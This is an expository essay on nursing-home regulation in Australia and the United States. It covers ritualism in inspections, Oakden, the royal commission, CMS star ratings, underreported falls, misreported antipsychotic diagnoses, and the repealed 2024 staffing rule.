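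Illinois recently introduced a different kind of bonus, which pays homes up to $38.68 a day for each Medicaid resident if they have enough staff for how ill their residents are (HealthDay, *Policy incentivizing high staffing of nursing homes may improve patient health*, 2026). Andrew Olenski and colleagues found a modest improvement in residents' health. Staffing is an input, so this result counts somewhat against the view that regulators should reward only outcomes. A likely explanation is that an extra nurse, unlike a rented pot plant, helps residents even if the home hired her only for the bonus. Illinois also pays for quality again, with $8.37 per Medicaid day for homes that have the top federal star rating, according to the Illinois Department of Healthcare and Family Services' January 2026 payment table.

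### When records and performances help

Nursing homes have good reason to keep records and follow routines, because staff cannot rely on memory. In American homes where the whole staff of aides might turn over in a year, an aide who started on Monday does not know which residents choke on solid food. She can look this up in a written plan, and a fixed routine makes her less likely to forget someone.

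Braithwaite and colleagues accept part of this. They think many staff want to comply but are overwhelmed and need reminding. They also describe records that solved a problem. One home marked each infection on a map of the building, with a different colour for each type, and saw that the marks clustered where staff left soiled sheets for the laundry.

The researchers were interested for the same reason in the handheld computers that some American homes were starting to use in 2006. A device on an aide's belt could beep when a resident was due to be turned and alert a supervisor if nobody responded. It could also check doses. A nurse in Maryland had queried a written order for 300 units of insulin, and the doctor told her it must mean 30. The correct dose was 3, and the resident died. A computer that compared the order with medical guidelines could have rejected both figures. But the researchers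 expected poorly paid aides to respond to the turning alerts by pressing "done" and planning to turn the resident later, just as they had filled in the paper charts.

The defence of written records is therefore much stronger for records that staff use than for records they keep for inspectors. A care plan does not help a new aide who cannot open it. High turnover also makes false entries more likely if it leaves too few experienced people to do the work. The turning and toileting studies took place in American homes with plenty of written routines, which often did not protect the residents.

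Record checks can also expose fraud. *Performing Regulation* (Heimer and Gazley, 2012) begins with a Chicago HIV clinic where a research coordinator was stealing payments meant for people in drug trials. A monitor checking the trial's paperwork noticed odd signatures on consent forms and reported them, which led to an investigation. The monitor caught the fraud because the coordinator had also forged documents, so the check might have missed a more careful thief whose paperwork was in order.

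The main part of the study concerns five other clinics, which the researchers observed between 2003 and 2007. Two were in the United States, and the others were in Uganda, South Africa and Thailand. The clinics treated patients and took part in research, and monitors visited regularly to check their records. Staff prepared for these visits as though for a performance. One coordinator in Uganda estimated that she spent a month preparing for a single visit.

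Heimer and Gazley expected ritualism and found some, but they also saw visits that began as a show and turned into cooperation. Monitors and staff complained to each other about the rules, exchanged tips and worked out together how to describe a problem to the monitor's superiors. As staff relaxed, monitors learned how the clinic really worked. Good paperwork often made this possible, because monitors took it as a first sign that the clinic was acting in good faith.

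This complicates the nursing-home researchers' account, in which paperwork mostly gets in the way of such conversations. But most people in the HIV clinics were strongly committed to the research and supported its regulation, whereas Braithwaite and colleagues thought many American nursing-home aides and managers were not committed to the regulator's aims. Friendly cooperation with a nursing home that only wants to pass inspection may end like the conversation about the bath temperature.

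Cooperation also depended on whether monitors could recognize signs that staff were trustworthy. Heimer and Gazley found it less often in the clinics outside the United States, where cultural differences and scarce resources made it harder for staff to win a monitor's trust. Heimer later argued in *When Regulation Travels* that monitoring based on distrust can reinforce existing disadvantages. A poor clinic may do good work but still look unreliable to a monitor who expects the paperwork of a rich one.

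### Fewer standards and more conversation

Braithwaite and colleagues propose that regulators use a small number of broad standards, judge compliance by how residents are living, and rely on discussion among inspectors, staff and residents to settle what each standard requires. The evidence for using a few broad standards is mainly that Australian raters agreed with one another.

The researchers' best example in support of attention to outcomes is physical restraint. The Australian standard required homes to use restraint correctly and appropriately. They judged that more than 90 per cent of the American homes they observed between 1987 and 1991 would have failed it. American inspectors passed most of these homes, including some where half the residents were tied up or sedated, because a doctor had signed an order for each restraint.

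Restraint use then fell sharply, alongside a campaign called Untie the Elderly. Campaigners arranged for managers of restraint-free homes to speak at conferences and in Congress, and researchers showed that using less restraint reduced staff workload. Inspectors stopped treating a doctor's order as enough and began to ask what alternatives the home had tried. When staff released residents from restraints and nothing terrible happened, they became more willing to release others. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that tougher punishment cannot explain the change, because enforcement fell almost continuously for eight years after 1989.

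This is good evidence that inspectors' questions can matter, but the 1987 Act, the campaign and the research all came within a few years of one another. Restraint is also unusually easy to detect, since anyone can see whether a resident is tied to a chair, while loneliness or a wrong drug is harder for inspectors to spot.

The case for conversation relies more on observation. The researchers cite studies in which care was better where relatives visited regularly or staff had more say in decisions. They also describe English inspectors, who had far weaker legal powers than American inspectors. If a home did not improve, an English inspector might return, arrange a stern letter from a senior official, call the owner to a formal meeting and then write a report that would worry the home's bank. Banks and hospitals seldom act over a missing form, so inspectors who needed their help had to show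 that residents were getting poor care. The researchers thought this made English inspection less ritualistic, but they had no measurements of English homes comparable to the Australian ratings.

They also wanted better jobs for care workers, especially American aides. They proposed publicly funded courses lasting weeks instead of years, each qualifying an aide for more skilled and better-paid work. There is some evidence that aides who help plan residents' care are less likely to leave. If so, including them in planning would also reduce the turnover that makes homes so dependent on written instructions.

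### A second pyramid

The original enforcement pyramid had no good place for rewards. If a regulator first tries persuasion and then offers money to homes that have not complied, a calculating manager will ignore the persuasion and wait for the money. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people behave worse when someone else bears the cost. Rewards at the bottom of the pyramid would be expensive and would suggest to managers that they need to obey the law only when it pays.

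Braithwaite and colleagues therefore propose a separate pyramid of supports and rewards. Inspectors would use the pyramid of sanctions to fix a home's problems and the pyramid of supports to build on what it does well:

| Step | Pyramid of sanctions | Pyramid of supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Education and persuasion about a problem | Education and persuasion about a strength |
| 2 | Shame for inaction | Informal praise for progress |
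| 3 | Sanctions to deter | A prize or grant |
| 4 | Heavier sanctions | Larger prizes or grants |
| Top | Closure of the home | A top national award |

Prizes would go to the best homes. Most grants would go to homes that had started out weak and were already improving, so a home could not earn one by letting its care get worse. A home that failed its residents would still face the pyramid of sanctions. The same home might receive both sanctions and support, such as a warning about its medication and praise for its activities.

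The lower steps of the new pyramid have the best evidence because of the Australian findings on praise. American managers also framed letters of congratulation from members of Congress and hung them in their lobbies. Braithwaite and colleagues think praise works because people receive it as a gift, whereas a payment can feel like an attempt to control them. They cite more than 100 studies on how outside rewards affect motivation, many of which found that people became less interested in an activity after the rewards stopped. Most of those studies were of children and students, so they are only indirect evidence of how nursing-home companies behave.

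Nobody had tested the two pyramids together, and the researchers call the combination a hypothesis. They worried that prizes would go to the homes that were best at winning them, so they wanted outside consultants to survey residents, and academics to check the evidence. The risk is serious, since QUIP led homes to hire pot plants and still won an award from a panel of distinguished judges.

Inspectors would also fail any home that could not identify the strengths and weaknesses it was working on and explain how it measured improvement. A committed manager could do this easily, but other managers could hire a consultant to write the answer. Australian regulators had already begun to ask homes for evidence of continuous improvement. Braithwaite and colleagues found real innovation in some responses and new rituals in others.

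## Australia from accreditation to the Aged Care Act 2024 (1997–2026)

Under the Aged Care Act 1997, accreditation replaced the 1987 inspections and introduced a demand for continuous improvement. Homes had to be accredited, normally for three years, by a government-owned company. The accreditation standards stayed in force until 2019, but they had lost much of their credibility by 2017, when investigators found appalling care at Oakden, a South Australian facility that had met every requirement the year before.

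### From inspection to accreditation

By the mid-1990s the 1987 inspection system had few defenders. The government had planned to inspect every home once a year but struggled to do so every two years, and consumer groups had turned to other causes. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the main industry association had once cooperated with inspectors but turned against them after Doug Moran, the head of the largest nursing-home chain, backed a rival association in 1988. The two associations competed for members by attacking the inspectors. Moran was also a major donor to the conservative Liberal Party, which came to power in 1996.

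According to ANAO, the federal auditor, the new government proposed accreditation in its 1996–97 Budget and set up the Aged Care Standards and Accreditation Agency in October 1997 to run it. Fees from homes were meant to cover most of the cost. In theory, a home with good systems would check its own quality in years without an inspection. The standards also let homes choose their own methods, which, according to Parliament of Australia's *The aged care standards and accreditation agency* (2004), allowed them to tailor care to their residents. Braithwaite and colleagues thought the government also chose accreditation because it did not want to pay for regular inspections.

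The Australian Government's *Quality of Care Principles 1997* (1997) set four standards, covering management, health and personal care, residents' lifestyle, and the building and its safety. Under these came 44 "expected outcomes", 17 of them on health and personal care, by the count in Aged Care Crisis' *Residential aged care*, a page by an advocacy group. Some were familiar. The outcome on pain, that residents should be as free of it as possible, was identical to the old one. The visits changed more than the wording did:

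| | Inspections from 1987 | Accreditation by 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly in theory, every two years or longer in practice | A full audit usually every three years, with shorter visits in between |
| Before the visit | The home usually gets notice | The home gets notice of the audit and writes an assessment of itself |
| Which residents inspectors interview | Inspectors choose them, often to follow up a worry from the tour | The director of nursing usually supplies names, and must include anyone who asks to speak |
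| Main question | How are residents living? | Does the home have systems that work, and can it prove it is improving? |

Under the old system, inspectors judged privacy by asking residents about it and watching whether staff knocked before entering. Under accreditation they still did some of this, but they spent more time studying the home's own surveys to see whether satisfaction with privacy was rising. Inspectors therefore depended more on evidence the home had produced and on residents its director had picked.

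Braithwaite and colleagues report that inspectors judged homes compliant in over 99 per cent of assessments of individual outcomes. At one home, three inspectors privately agreed that they were worried about the care, then reported no failings to the managers. Other inspectors said supervisors overturned their findings without explanation. The agency's target was for 94 per cent of homes to be fully compliant at any time, and in 2004–05 it reported 98.7 per cent. It reached that figure by counting homes as compliant if they had failed an inspection but later fixed the problem.

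The health department replied that accreditation did separate good homes from bad ones. In the first round, 93 per cent of the homes that stayed in business received three years' accreditation, while 74 per cent of those that soon left the industry received two years or less. Braithwaite and colleagues point out that a home already planning to close might have been more likely to get a short accreditation period.

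Continuous improvement also produced rituals. Homes logged their improvements, and many entries were routine repairs, such as fixing a loose handrail. One director of nursing listed improvements at the front of her notebook and kept a second list at the back for the next visit. An inspector who was running out of time said she needed three improvements under one standard, and did not seem to mind which. The researchers also heard of homes "letting something slip so you can improve it later".

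Even so, the researchers thought accreditation was doing some good. In the old system 94 per cent of homes had passed the standard on pain, mainly, they believed, because inspectors did not look very hard for it. Now homes were bringing in consultants who measured pain with tested scales. A good inspector could also still begin an inquiry with a resident's care. In 2005 one noticed an old dressing curling at the edges, and the resident told her that no nurse had checked the wound since dressing it. Only one other resident had a wound, so the inspector also checked the records of a resident who had recently died. She found that staff had failed to follow up all three wounds in the residents' care plans and recorded a failing, although she feared her own agency would side with the home.

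### Oakden

Oakden was a state mental health service for old people, including some with severe dementia. In 1998 two of its wards sought federal accreditation as nursing homes, which moved them from state to federal funding. Carnell and Paterson (2017), in *Review of National Aged Care Quality Regulatory Processes*, examined for the federal government why its regulators had missed what was happening there. They reconstructed this record:

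| Audit | Outcomes met (of 44) | Agency's decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 18 | Keeps Oakden accredited, against its inspectors' advice |
| March 2008 | 30 | Accreditation runs to October (the agency's records conflict on whether it first withdrew it) |
| August 2008 | 44 | About six months |
| February 2009 | 44 | One year |
| February 2010 | 44 | Three years, although the inspectors recommended two |
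| February 2013 | 44 | Three years |
| February 2016 | 44 | Three years |

After the first of these audits, the agency gave Oakden until the end of February 2008 to make at least 139 improvements. The government also made Oakden appoint two nurse advisers, who resigned within a month because they doubted that the facility and its staff were willing to change. A resident died after an incident with another resident on the day of the deadline, and six months later inspectors found nothing wrong at the facility.

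From 2013 to 2015 the agency made one unannounced visit a year between audits, the minimum under government policy. Inspectors sometimes noted problems with medication or pain relief, but they still passed the home. In early 2016 staff gave a resident, Bob Spriggs, ten times his prescribed dose of a medicine, and he went to hospital with unexplained bruises. His family complained to state officials, who did not tell the federal regulators. An inspector who visited in November 2016 noticed no problems, and the regulators learned of the case from a news report two months later.

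Aaron Groves, the state's chief psychiatrist, led the investigation that followed. His team found that staff had restrained residents unlawfully, probably for convenience or as punishment. In a practice called "floor time", staff also left distressed residents lying on the floor if they decided help could wait. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The aged care system* quotes the team's description of Oakden as "more like a mental institution from the middle of the last century". The state closed the two wards in June 2017.

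Groves's team read clinical records dating back to 2005 and saw no appreciable change in how residents fared. The rise from 18 outcomes to 44 therefore did not reflect better care. Staff had learned which documents inspectors expected and what to tell them, but Oakden "became no better at providing safe or better quality care". This is close to what Braithwaite and colleagues meant by ritualism, although Groves's team was examining a mental health service and had no stake in a theory of regulation.

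The audits that found full compliance lasted two or three days, while those that found serious failings took nine days in 2007, five in 2008 and nearly two weeks in 2017. Time alone cannot explain the difference, because inspectors on the longer visits already had reason to expect trouble. But in February 2017, two inspectors who read incident reports and medication charts on an ordinary visit found several problems that their colleague had missed the previous November.

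Carnell and Paterson blamed the design of the system more than the inspectors. One of the 44 expected outcomes required a home to have "documented" its vision, values and commitment to quality, which a home could meet by writing them down. No regulation dealt explicitly with restraints. Homes also knew when their main audit would be, and nearly all of them could expect three years' accreditation if they passed. The reviewers traced 57 homes that had incurred government sanctions in the previous decade and found that all but three later regained three-year accreditation. More than 80 per cent of them had done so faster than Oakden, so the agency had been stricter with Oakden than with most sanctioned homes.

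Industry groups argued that Oakden was a poor guide to other homes because it had unusual residents and two sets of regulators. Carnell and Paterson accepted that failures this severe were probably rare and believed Australian care was generally good. But about half of all nursing-home residents have dementia, and most of Oakden's failings could have occurred in any home. The share of homes that met all 44 outcomes had risen from 64 per cent in 2000 to 97.8 per cent in 2015. After Oakden, the reviewers did not think they could rely on such figures alone, and Australia had no mature quality indicators to use instead.

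### The royal commission and the rival explanations

In 2018, after more reports of abuse and neglect, the government announced a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety's *Final Report* (2021) calls the number of people who had experienced substandard care "inexcusably high". The two commissioners, Tony Pagone and Lynelle Briggs, wrote separate assessments of its extent. The data available to them were inconsistent, often poor, and based on no clear definition of good or bad care. The regulator had recorded 44 judgements about every home for two decades, but these did not give the commissioners a reliable measure.

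The commissioners listed ineffective regulation among the causes, along with insufficient funding, an undervalued workforce and poor management by some providers. Pagone, quoted in The Weekly Source's *Six key takeaways from the Royal Commission's Final Report*, used the researchers' own vocabulary when he called ritualistic regulation "a natural consequence of the Government's desire to restrain expenditure in aged care". On this view, a government that has not funded good care cannot insist on it, so it settles for regulation that looks demanding.

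Money clearly matters. After 1998 Oakden tried to provide the same specialist service with less funding. Spending on regulation was also small. Of the $27 billion Australia spent on aged care in 2018–19, only $147 million, about half of one per cent, was classed as spending on aged care quality. But a shortage of money explains poor care better than it explains perfect scores, and a cheap inspection need not be ritualistic. Braithwaite and colleagues say that the 1987 inspections were also badly under-resourced, yet judged that they improved care considerably in the early years. By their account, the lack of money wore the system down until hardly anyone would defend it.

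Short staffing has similar limits as an explanation. Under the 1997 Act, homes no longer had to report their staffing or how they spent their funding, so a home could cut staff without the regulator knowing. Overworked staff may well record care they had no time to give, but it is harder to blame short staffing for "floor time" or the use of restraint as punishment. Ritualism does not explain these practices either, though it helps to explain why inspectors failed to notice them.

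Weak enforcement is a better explanation, at least for the early years at Oakden. In December 2007, inspectors saw what was wrong and wanted to withdraw accreditation, but the agency overruled them. Such leniency was typical. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the federal government had closed only three homes in a decade by revoking their approval, and in the 2005 financial year it imposed sanctions on 12 of about 3,000 homes. By 2010, however, inspectors were reporting full compliance at Oakden, so the agency had nothing to enforce. Tougher penalties would have made no difference there between then and 2016 unless inspectors had also looked at different evidence.

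Weak enforcement may have helped make the inspections ritualistic. Inspectors have less reason to record a failing if they expect their superiors to overrule them, as some told the researchers. The two failures cannot be separated in the Australian record because the same agency was responsible for both.

### New standards, stars and minutes

Reform had begun before the royal commission reported. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 119, 2017–18* (2018), a single set of Aged Care Quality Standards was to replace four existing sets from July 2019. The draft that Carnell and Paterson saw in 2017 had eight standards, each with an outcome in a resident's words, such as "I am treated with dignity and respect". These outcomes returned to the spirit of the 1987 standards. But each standard also listed requirements that the organisation had to demonstrate, so a home that was good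 at producing evidence could still have an advantage.

The government also brought accreditation, monitoring and complaints together under one regulator, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, much as Carnell and Paterson had recommended. This dealt with the poor communication between federal agencies, though a new organisation may keep its predecessors' habits. The government soon commissioned a review of the regulator, and Tune's *Report of the Independent Capability Review* (2023) recommended ways to make it more capable.

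The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety made 148 recommendations, and Wells (2022), the minister for aged care, introduced a law in response. Homes now have public star ratings and must provide residents with a minimum amount of care time, usually called care minutes. Carnell and Paterson had proposed star ratings in 2017, modelled on the ratings that English regulators publish, because families had almost no way to compare homes. The commission's *Final Report Volume 3A* also takes up the idea.

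Star ratings make inspectors' findings easier to understand but not more accurate. If the government had published star ratings based on compliance in 2016, Oakden would have received the top rating. A fair test of the ratings would therefore compare them with evidence that neither the home nor its inspectors produced, such as independent interviews with residents or hospital records of falls and medication errors. If ratings rose while the results from these sources stayed the same, as clinical outcomes did at Oakden, homes would probably have become better at earning stars without improving care.

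Care minutes are an input standard, the kind Australia moved away from in 1987. The Illinois staffing bonus suggests such a standard can help residents, but minutes do not measure what a nurse does, so a home could meet its target with staff who spend much of the shift on paperwork.

The Aged Care Act 2024 replaced the 1997 Act on 1 November 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Aged care in Australia*. It includes a statement of residents' rights and is accompanied by stronger quality standards. Coker, a government member of parliament, said the standards require providers to involve their workers in planning staffing and care. This could help prevent care plans that aides never see, provided the consultation is more than a formality.

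In the *Summary of the 2025 progress report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the reforms, concluded that they fell short of the transformation the royal commission had wanted. The Inspector-General also had serious questions about whether there were enough mechanisms to support care based on residents' rights. The assessment covers reforms up to January 2025, before the new Act took effect.

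Ageing Australia (2026), the providers' national association, told a Senate inquiry that administrative work had grown, particularly since the new Act, and that homes were spending more on it when the money should go to care. If that is right, a law about residents' rights has increased the paperwork that the royal commission's critics of ritual wanted to get away from. But Braithwaite and colleagues heard providers in Australia, England and the United States make the same complaint about every system they studied. The researchers thought the complaint usually had some truth in it, but that providers would have made it whether or not it was true.

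## The United States under star ratings and self-reported measures (2008–2026)

The United States began publishing star ratings for nursing homes in December 2008, more than a decade before Australia did. Homes that take Medicare or Medicaid money get between one and five stars on a federal website, now called Care Compare, so families can compare homes without reading inspection reports. The ratings gave managers a new reason to worry about their homes' numbers, many of which the homes report themselves. Researchers who checked these numbers against hospital bills and payroll records found large discrepancies.

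### How a home earns its stars

According to CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), a home's overall rating combines three separate ratings:

| Rating | What it covers | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | The number, scope and severity of deficiencies, and repeat visits to check on them | State inspectors |
| Staffing | Three measures of nursing hours and three of staff turnover | The home, from payroll records that CMS audits |
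| Quality measures | 15 measures of residents' health and treatment | The home's own assessments for ten of them, and Medicare bills for five |

CMS assigns points against a home for each deficiency, according to its place on the federal grid of scope and severity. An isolated deficiency that could cause more than minimal harm usually counts for 4 points, and widespread immediate jeopardy for at least 150. CMS then compares each home only with others in its state, because inspectors cite homes inconsistently from state to state. The best 10 per cent get five stars and the worst 20 per cent get one. If care became worse in every home in a state, about as many homes would still have five stars.

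CMS used to count a home's last three regular inspections. Since July 2025 it has counted two, because a backlog had left some of the oldest results badly out of date. In *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), CMS attributes the backlog to the pandemic and to an inspection budget that has not grown since 2015, although complaint investigations have increased by more than 20 per cent.

A home's overall rating starts with its inspection rating. The home gains a star if it has five stars for staffing and another if it has five for quality measures, and it loses a star for a one-star rating in either. If inspectors have recently cited a home for abuse that harmed a resident, CMS limits its inspection rating to two stars, but the home can still reach four stars overall by gaining both extra stars.

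Every six months, CMS also raises the scores that homes need for their quality stars, by half the industry's recent rate of improvement. LeadingAge expected the latest increase in July 2026. These increases stop the ratings from creeping upwards, but if some of the reported improvement isn't real, homes that report honestly have to meet a standard raised partly by other homes' false figures.

### Falls missing from the records

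Serious falls are a good test of self-reporting because hospitals bill Medicare for treating them, which leaves a record outside the nursing home. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, used these bills to identify 150,828 falls with major injury among residents between 2011 and 2015. They checked whether the home had reported each fall in the assessment it completed when the resident left for hospital. They included only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home almost certainly knew what had happened.

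Homes had reported 57.5 per cent of these falls. The reporting rate was 59.0 per cent for white residents and 46.4 per cent for others. Fall rates on the federal website correlated only weakly (0.22) with the rates that Sanghavi and colleagues calculated from the bills, so families could learn very little from them. The stars were no more informative, since even among the fifth of homes with the most falls, at least three-quarters had four or five stars for quality measures.

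The health department's inspector general later reported much the same in HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that investigators examined. Families who chose a home for its low fall rate may therefore have chosen one that underreported falls. CMS agreed that it should make the data more accurate and convened an expert panel in May 2025 to discuss changes (CMS, *NHQI Spotlights and Announcements*, 2025), but the inspector general still lists both of the report's recommendations as unimplemented.

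Homes have an obvious motive for leaving falls out, and another result from Sanghavi and colleagues fits that explanation. When a new resident arrives, the home records whether the person fell during the previous month. Nobody could blame the home for these earlier falls. Homes reported 94.3 per cent of them, a much higher rate than for falls in their own care, even though staff had to learn about the earlier falls from relatives and medical records.

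But the wish for a better rating cannot explain all of the unreported falls. Only falls by long-stay residents counted towards the stars, so a home that cared only about its rating would have had more reason to hide those. Yet homes reported 62.9 per cent of them, compared with 47.2 per cent of falls by short-stay residents. Homes also reported more falls when asked whether a resident had fallen at all, with rates of 63 to 83 per cent for different groups of residents. Some nurses may have recorded the fall before they knew how serious the injury was. If so, few corrected the record, because the results barely changed when the researchers included later assessments.

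### Staffing before and after payroll records

The staffing rating once relied on self-reports too. Homes told the government how many staff they had during a short period around the annual inspection, and officials rarely checked the figures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required homes to submit payroll data instead. CMS began collecting the data in 2016 and has used it for the ratings since April 2018.

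Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) describes a study in which Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski examined payroll records from 15,399 homes for the year from April 2017 and compared them with the staffing that homes had reported under the old system. The trade publication McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that 70 per cent of the homes had claimed more staff under the old system than their payrolls showed.

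Exaggeration accounted for only part of the difference. The payroll data showed that staffing rose in the weeks around an inspection and returned to normal afterwards, so some homes may have accurately reported their staffing for a period that was unlike the rest of the year. More than half of the homes reached the staffing level CMS expected for their residents on fewer than one day in five. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that homes provided about 17 per cent fewer nursing hours per resident at weekends than on weekdays.

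Industry groups objected that payroll records understate staffing because they deduct meal breaks and leave out the extra hours of salaried staff. The researchers accepted that the records might be inaccurate for salaried staff, but pointed out that four in five nursing-home employees are paid by the hour. The objection also does not explain why staffing in the same payroll records rises around inspections.

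These staffing fluctuations probably matter to residents. In *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*, Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2023) studied 14,717 homes and compared those with similar average staffing. Quality was lower where the number of nurse aides or licensed practical nurses (who have less training than registered nurses) often dropped well below the home's average. Poor management could cause both problems, so the study does not prove that the fluctuations themselves harmed residents.

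Payroll reporting made it harder to hide such gaps. A home now gets one star for staffing if it has no registered nurse on four or more days in a quarter. It also gets one star for three months if auditors find a significant difference between the hours it reported and the hours they can verify.

### Diagnoses that improve a score

Antipsychotic drugs can quieten residents with dementia who shout or wander, but they are dangerous for these residents, and staff can use them as a chemical restraint. CMS began publishing each home's rate of antipsychotic use in 2012 and added it to the star ratings in 2015. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, because the drugs may be appropriate for them. Otherwise, homes that specialise in schizophrenia care would score badly for treating their residents properly. However, homes report the diagnoses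 as well as the drug use, so a home could lower its published rate by falsely recording that a resident on antipsychotics has schizophrenia.

In the invented home below, staff record schizophrenia for five more residents who are already taking an antipsychotic:

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long-stay residents | 100 | 100 |
| Residents taking an antipsychotic | 20 | 20 |
| Residents recorded as having schizophrenia, all taking the drug | 5 | 10 |
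| Residents who count towards the measure | 95 | 90 |
| Those among them who take the drug | 15 | 10 |
| Published rate | 15.8% | 11.1% |

The published rate falls by almost a third, although every resident is taking the same drugs as before.

Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared homes' assessments of 238,778 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019 with Medicare records. Only 54.8 per cent of the schizophrenia diagnoses in the assessments had a matching diagnosis in the previous year's Medicare records. Homes also failed to record about 12 per cent of the antipsychotic use that appeared in Medicare's prescription data.

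A diagnosis without a matching bill may still be correct. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia might go a year without a bill that mentions it, and the records of private Medicare plans are incomplete. However, the two errors that Chen and Grabowski found both make a home look better, which would be unlikely if staff were only careless.

In January 2023 CMS began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses. A home that fails an audit gets one star for its quality measures for six months, which also lowers its overall rating by one star. These audits were still changing homes' ratings in September 2025, according to a CMS memorandum (2025).

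Since January 2026, CMS has also used Medicare and Medicaid records to find drugs that homes did not report and to check the diagnoses that exclude residents from the measure. The agency calculated that this would raise the national rate from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. Some of the increase comes from counting prescriptions outside the seven days that an assessment covers, so misreporting does not explain all of it. The new method at first wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and CMS corrected this error in April 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide*.

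### Telling ritualism from cheating

There are several ways a home can get a good score without giving good care, and only some are ritualistic. A nurse who knows that a resident broke a hip in a fall but records no fall is falsifying the record. This is not ritualism, because she has not followed the reporting procedure.

Nursing homes can engage in game-playing without falsifying any records. A manager who brings in extra staff because an inspection is due still reports real payroll hours. In another example, California requires homes with 100 or more beds to have a registered nurse on duty around the clock. *California nursing homes cluster just below a staffing-rule cutoff* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Alden Cheng and Riley League found homes in historical records were 158 times as likely to report 99 beds as 100. A home that stays at 99 beds obeys the law, but its residents do not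 get the night nurse lawmakers intended.

A ritualistic nurse fills in the assessment because it is due, with no plan to raise the home's star rating and no expectation that anyone will use it to prevent the next fall. She therefore doesn't correct it when the hospital finds a fracture. The poor reporting of short-stay falls looks more like ritualism than an attempt to win stars, but nobody can tell from the data alone, because lying and neglecting the form leave the same discrepancy between the assessment and the hospital bill.

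Audits and penalties can discourage false entries, but the California rule needs to be redesigned, perhaps so that the nursing requirement rises gradually with the number of residents. Neither remedy would make a ritualistic home use its assessments to improve care. If CMS took fall rates directly from hospital bills, the published figures would be much more accurate, but staff might still not fix hazards such as loose rugs.

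The American record also shows that it matters who produces a number, as well as whether it measures an input or an outcome. Serious falls are an outcome that matters to residents, but homes failed to report over two-fifths of them. Nursing hours are an input, and they became harder to fake once the government took them from payrolls.

Braithwaite and colleagues favoured visits in which inspectors look at residents and talk to them. The evidence on falls is a reason not to replace such visits with data that homes report about themselves. Data from other sources can also create bad incentives. Several of the quality measures that CMS calculates from bills count trips to hospital, so a home could improve its score by not sending a sick resident who ought to go.

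### What regulation achieved

Regulation has still helped American nursing-home residents. The clearest example is the steep fall in physical restraint after the 1987 reform. Visitors can see restraints, so homes could not have produced that fall just by changing their records.

Nursing homes could have replaced physical restraints with drugs, so the trend in antipsychotic use matters. In 2012 CMS started a campaign to reduce that use through staff training, public reporting, better-trained inspectors and stricter enforcement. Chen and Grabowski cite research in which potentially inappropriate use among long-stay residents fell by 33 per cent over the next five years. That figure excludes residents with any of the three qualifying diagnoses, so false diagnoses could account for some of the fall.

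CMS's new measure raises the national rate by about a sixth, which gives a rough idea of how much homes understated drug use. If their records were perfect in 2012 and understated drug use by that much five years later, the real fall was about 22 per cent instead of 33. The errors may have been larger before the audits began, but homes probably made some of them before 2012 as well. Many residents probably did stop receiving drugs they should not have had. The campaign combined enforcement, training and publicity, so the figures cannot show which of them caused the fall.

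Even the rise in staffing around inspections is evidence that regulators can influence homes, and it gives residents more nurses for a couple of weeks. Geng and colleagues did not propose to punish homes for this temporary increase. Grabowski suggested that inspectors should know whether the staffing they see is typical, which they can now learn from the payroll data.

### The staffing rule of 2024

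In May 2024 the Biden administration tried to set a minimum that would apply every day of the year. Federal law already required a registered nurse for eight hours a day. The new rule required one on site at all times and set minimum hours of care:

| Staff | Minimum hours per resident per day | Eight-hour shifts per day in a home with 100 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.55 | About 7 |
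| Nurse aides | 2.45 | About 31 |
| All nursing staff | 3.48 | About 44 |

The minimums for registered nurses and for all nursing staff were below what homes provided on average. Williams and colleagues had found an average of 3.85 nursing hours per resident per day in 2017 and 2018, including 0.66 from registered nurses. The two minimums were aimed at homes well below the average and at days when other homes were short-staffed. Most homes had until May 2026 to meet the first requirements, and rural homes had until 2029 to meet the last.

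None of the minimums took effect. Republican-led states and industry groups, including LeadingAge and the American Health Care Association, sued to stop the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). Federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down its main provisions in 2025. The Texas judge relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great importance. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing the minimums through September 2034.

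CMS then withdrew the minimum staffing standards altogether. *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, restored the requirement for a registered nurse eight hours a day and a full-time director of nursing. Officials argued that a single national standard does not account for differences in how ill residents are and how many nurses live nearby. Rural and tribal homes had warned that, even with the rule's exemptions, they could not find enough staff and some would close. Residents with no other home within reach would then not benefit from the standard.

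The rule would also have been expensive. CMS estimates that the repeal will save homes, patients and those who pay for care about $55 billion over ten years, but cost Medicare $3.3 billion. The $55 billion estimate is probably too high because it generally ignores the exemptions.

Supporters of the rule emphasise deaths. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a report by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff, cites a projection by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. That projection depends on homes hiring the nurses and on the nurses making the expected difference. Health improved modestly after Illinois introduced its staffing bonus, which suggests that extra staff do help but cannot confirm a number of that size.

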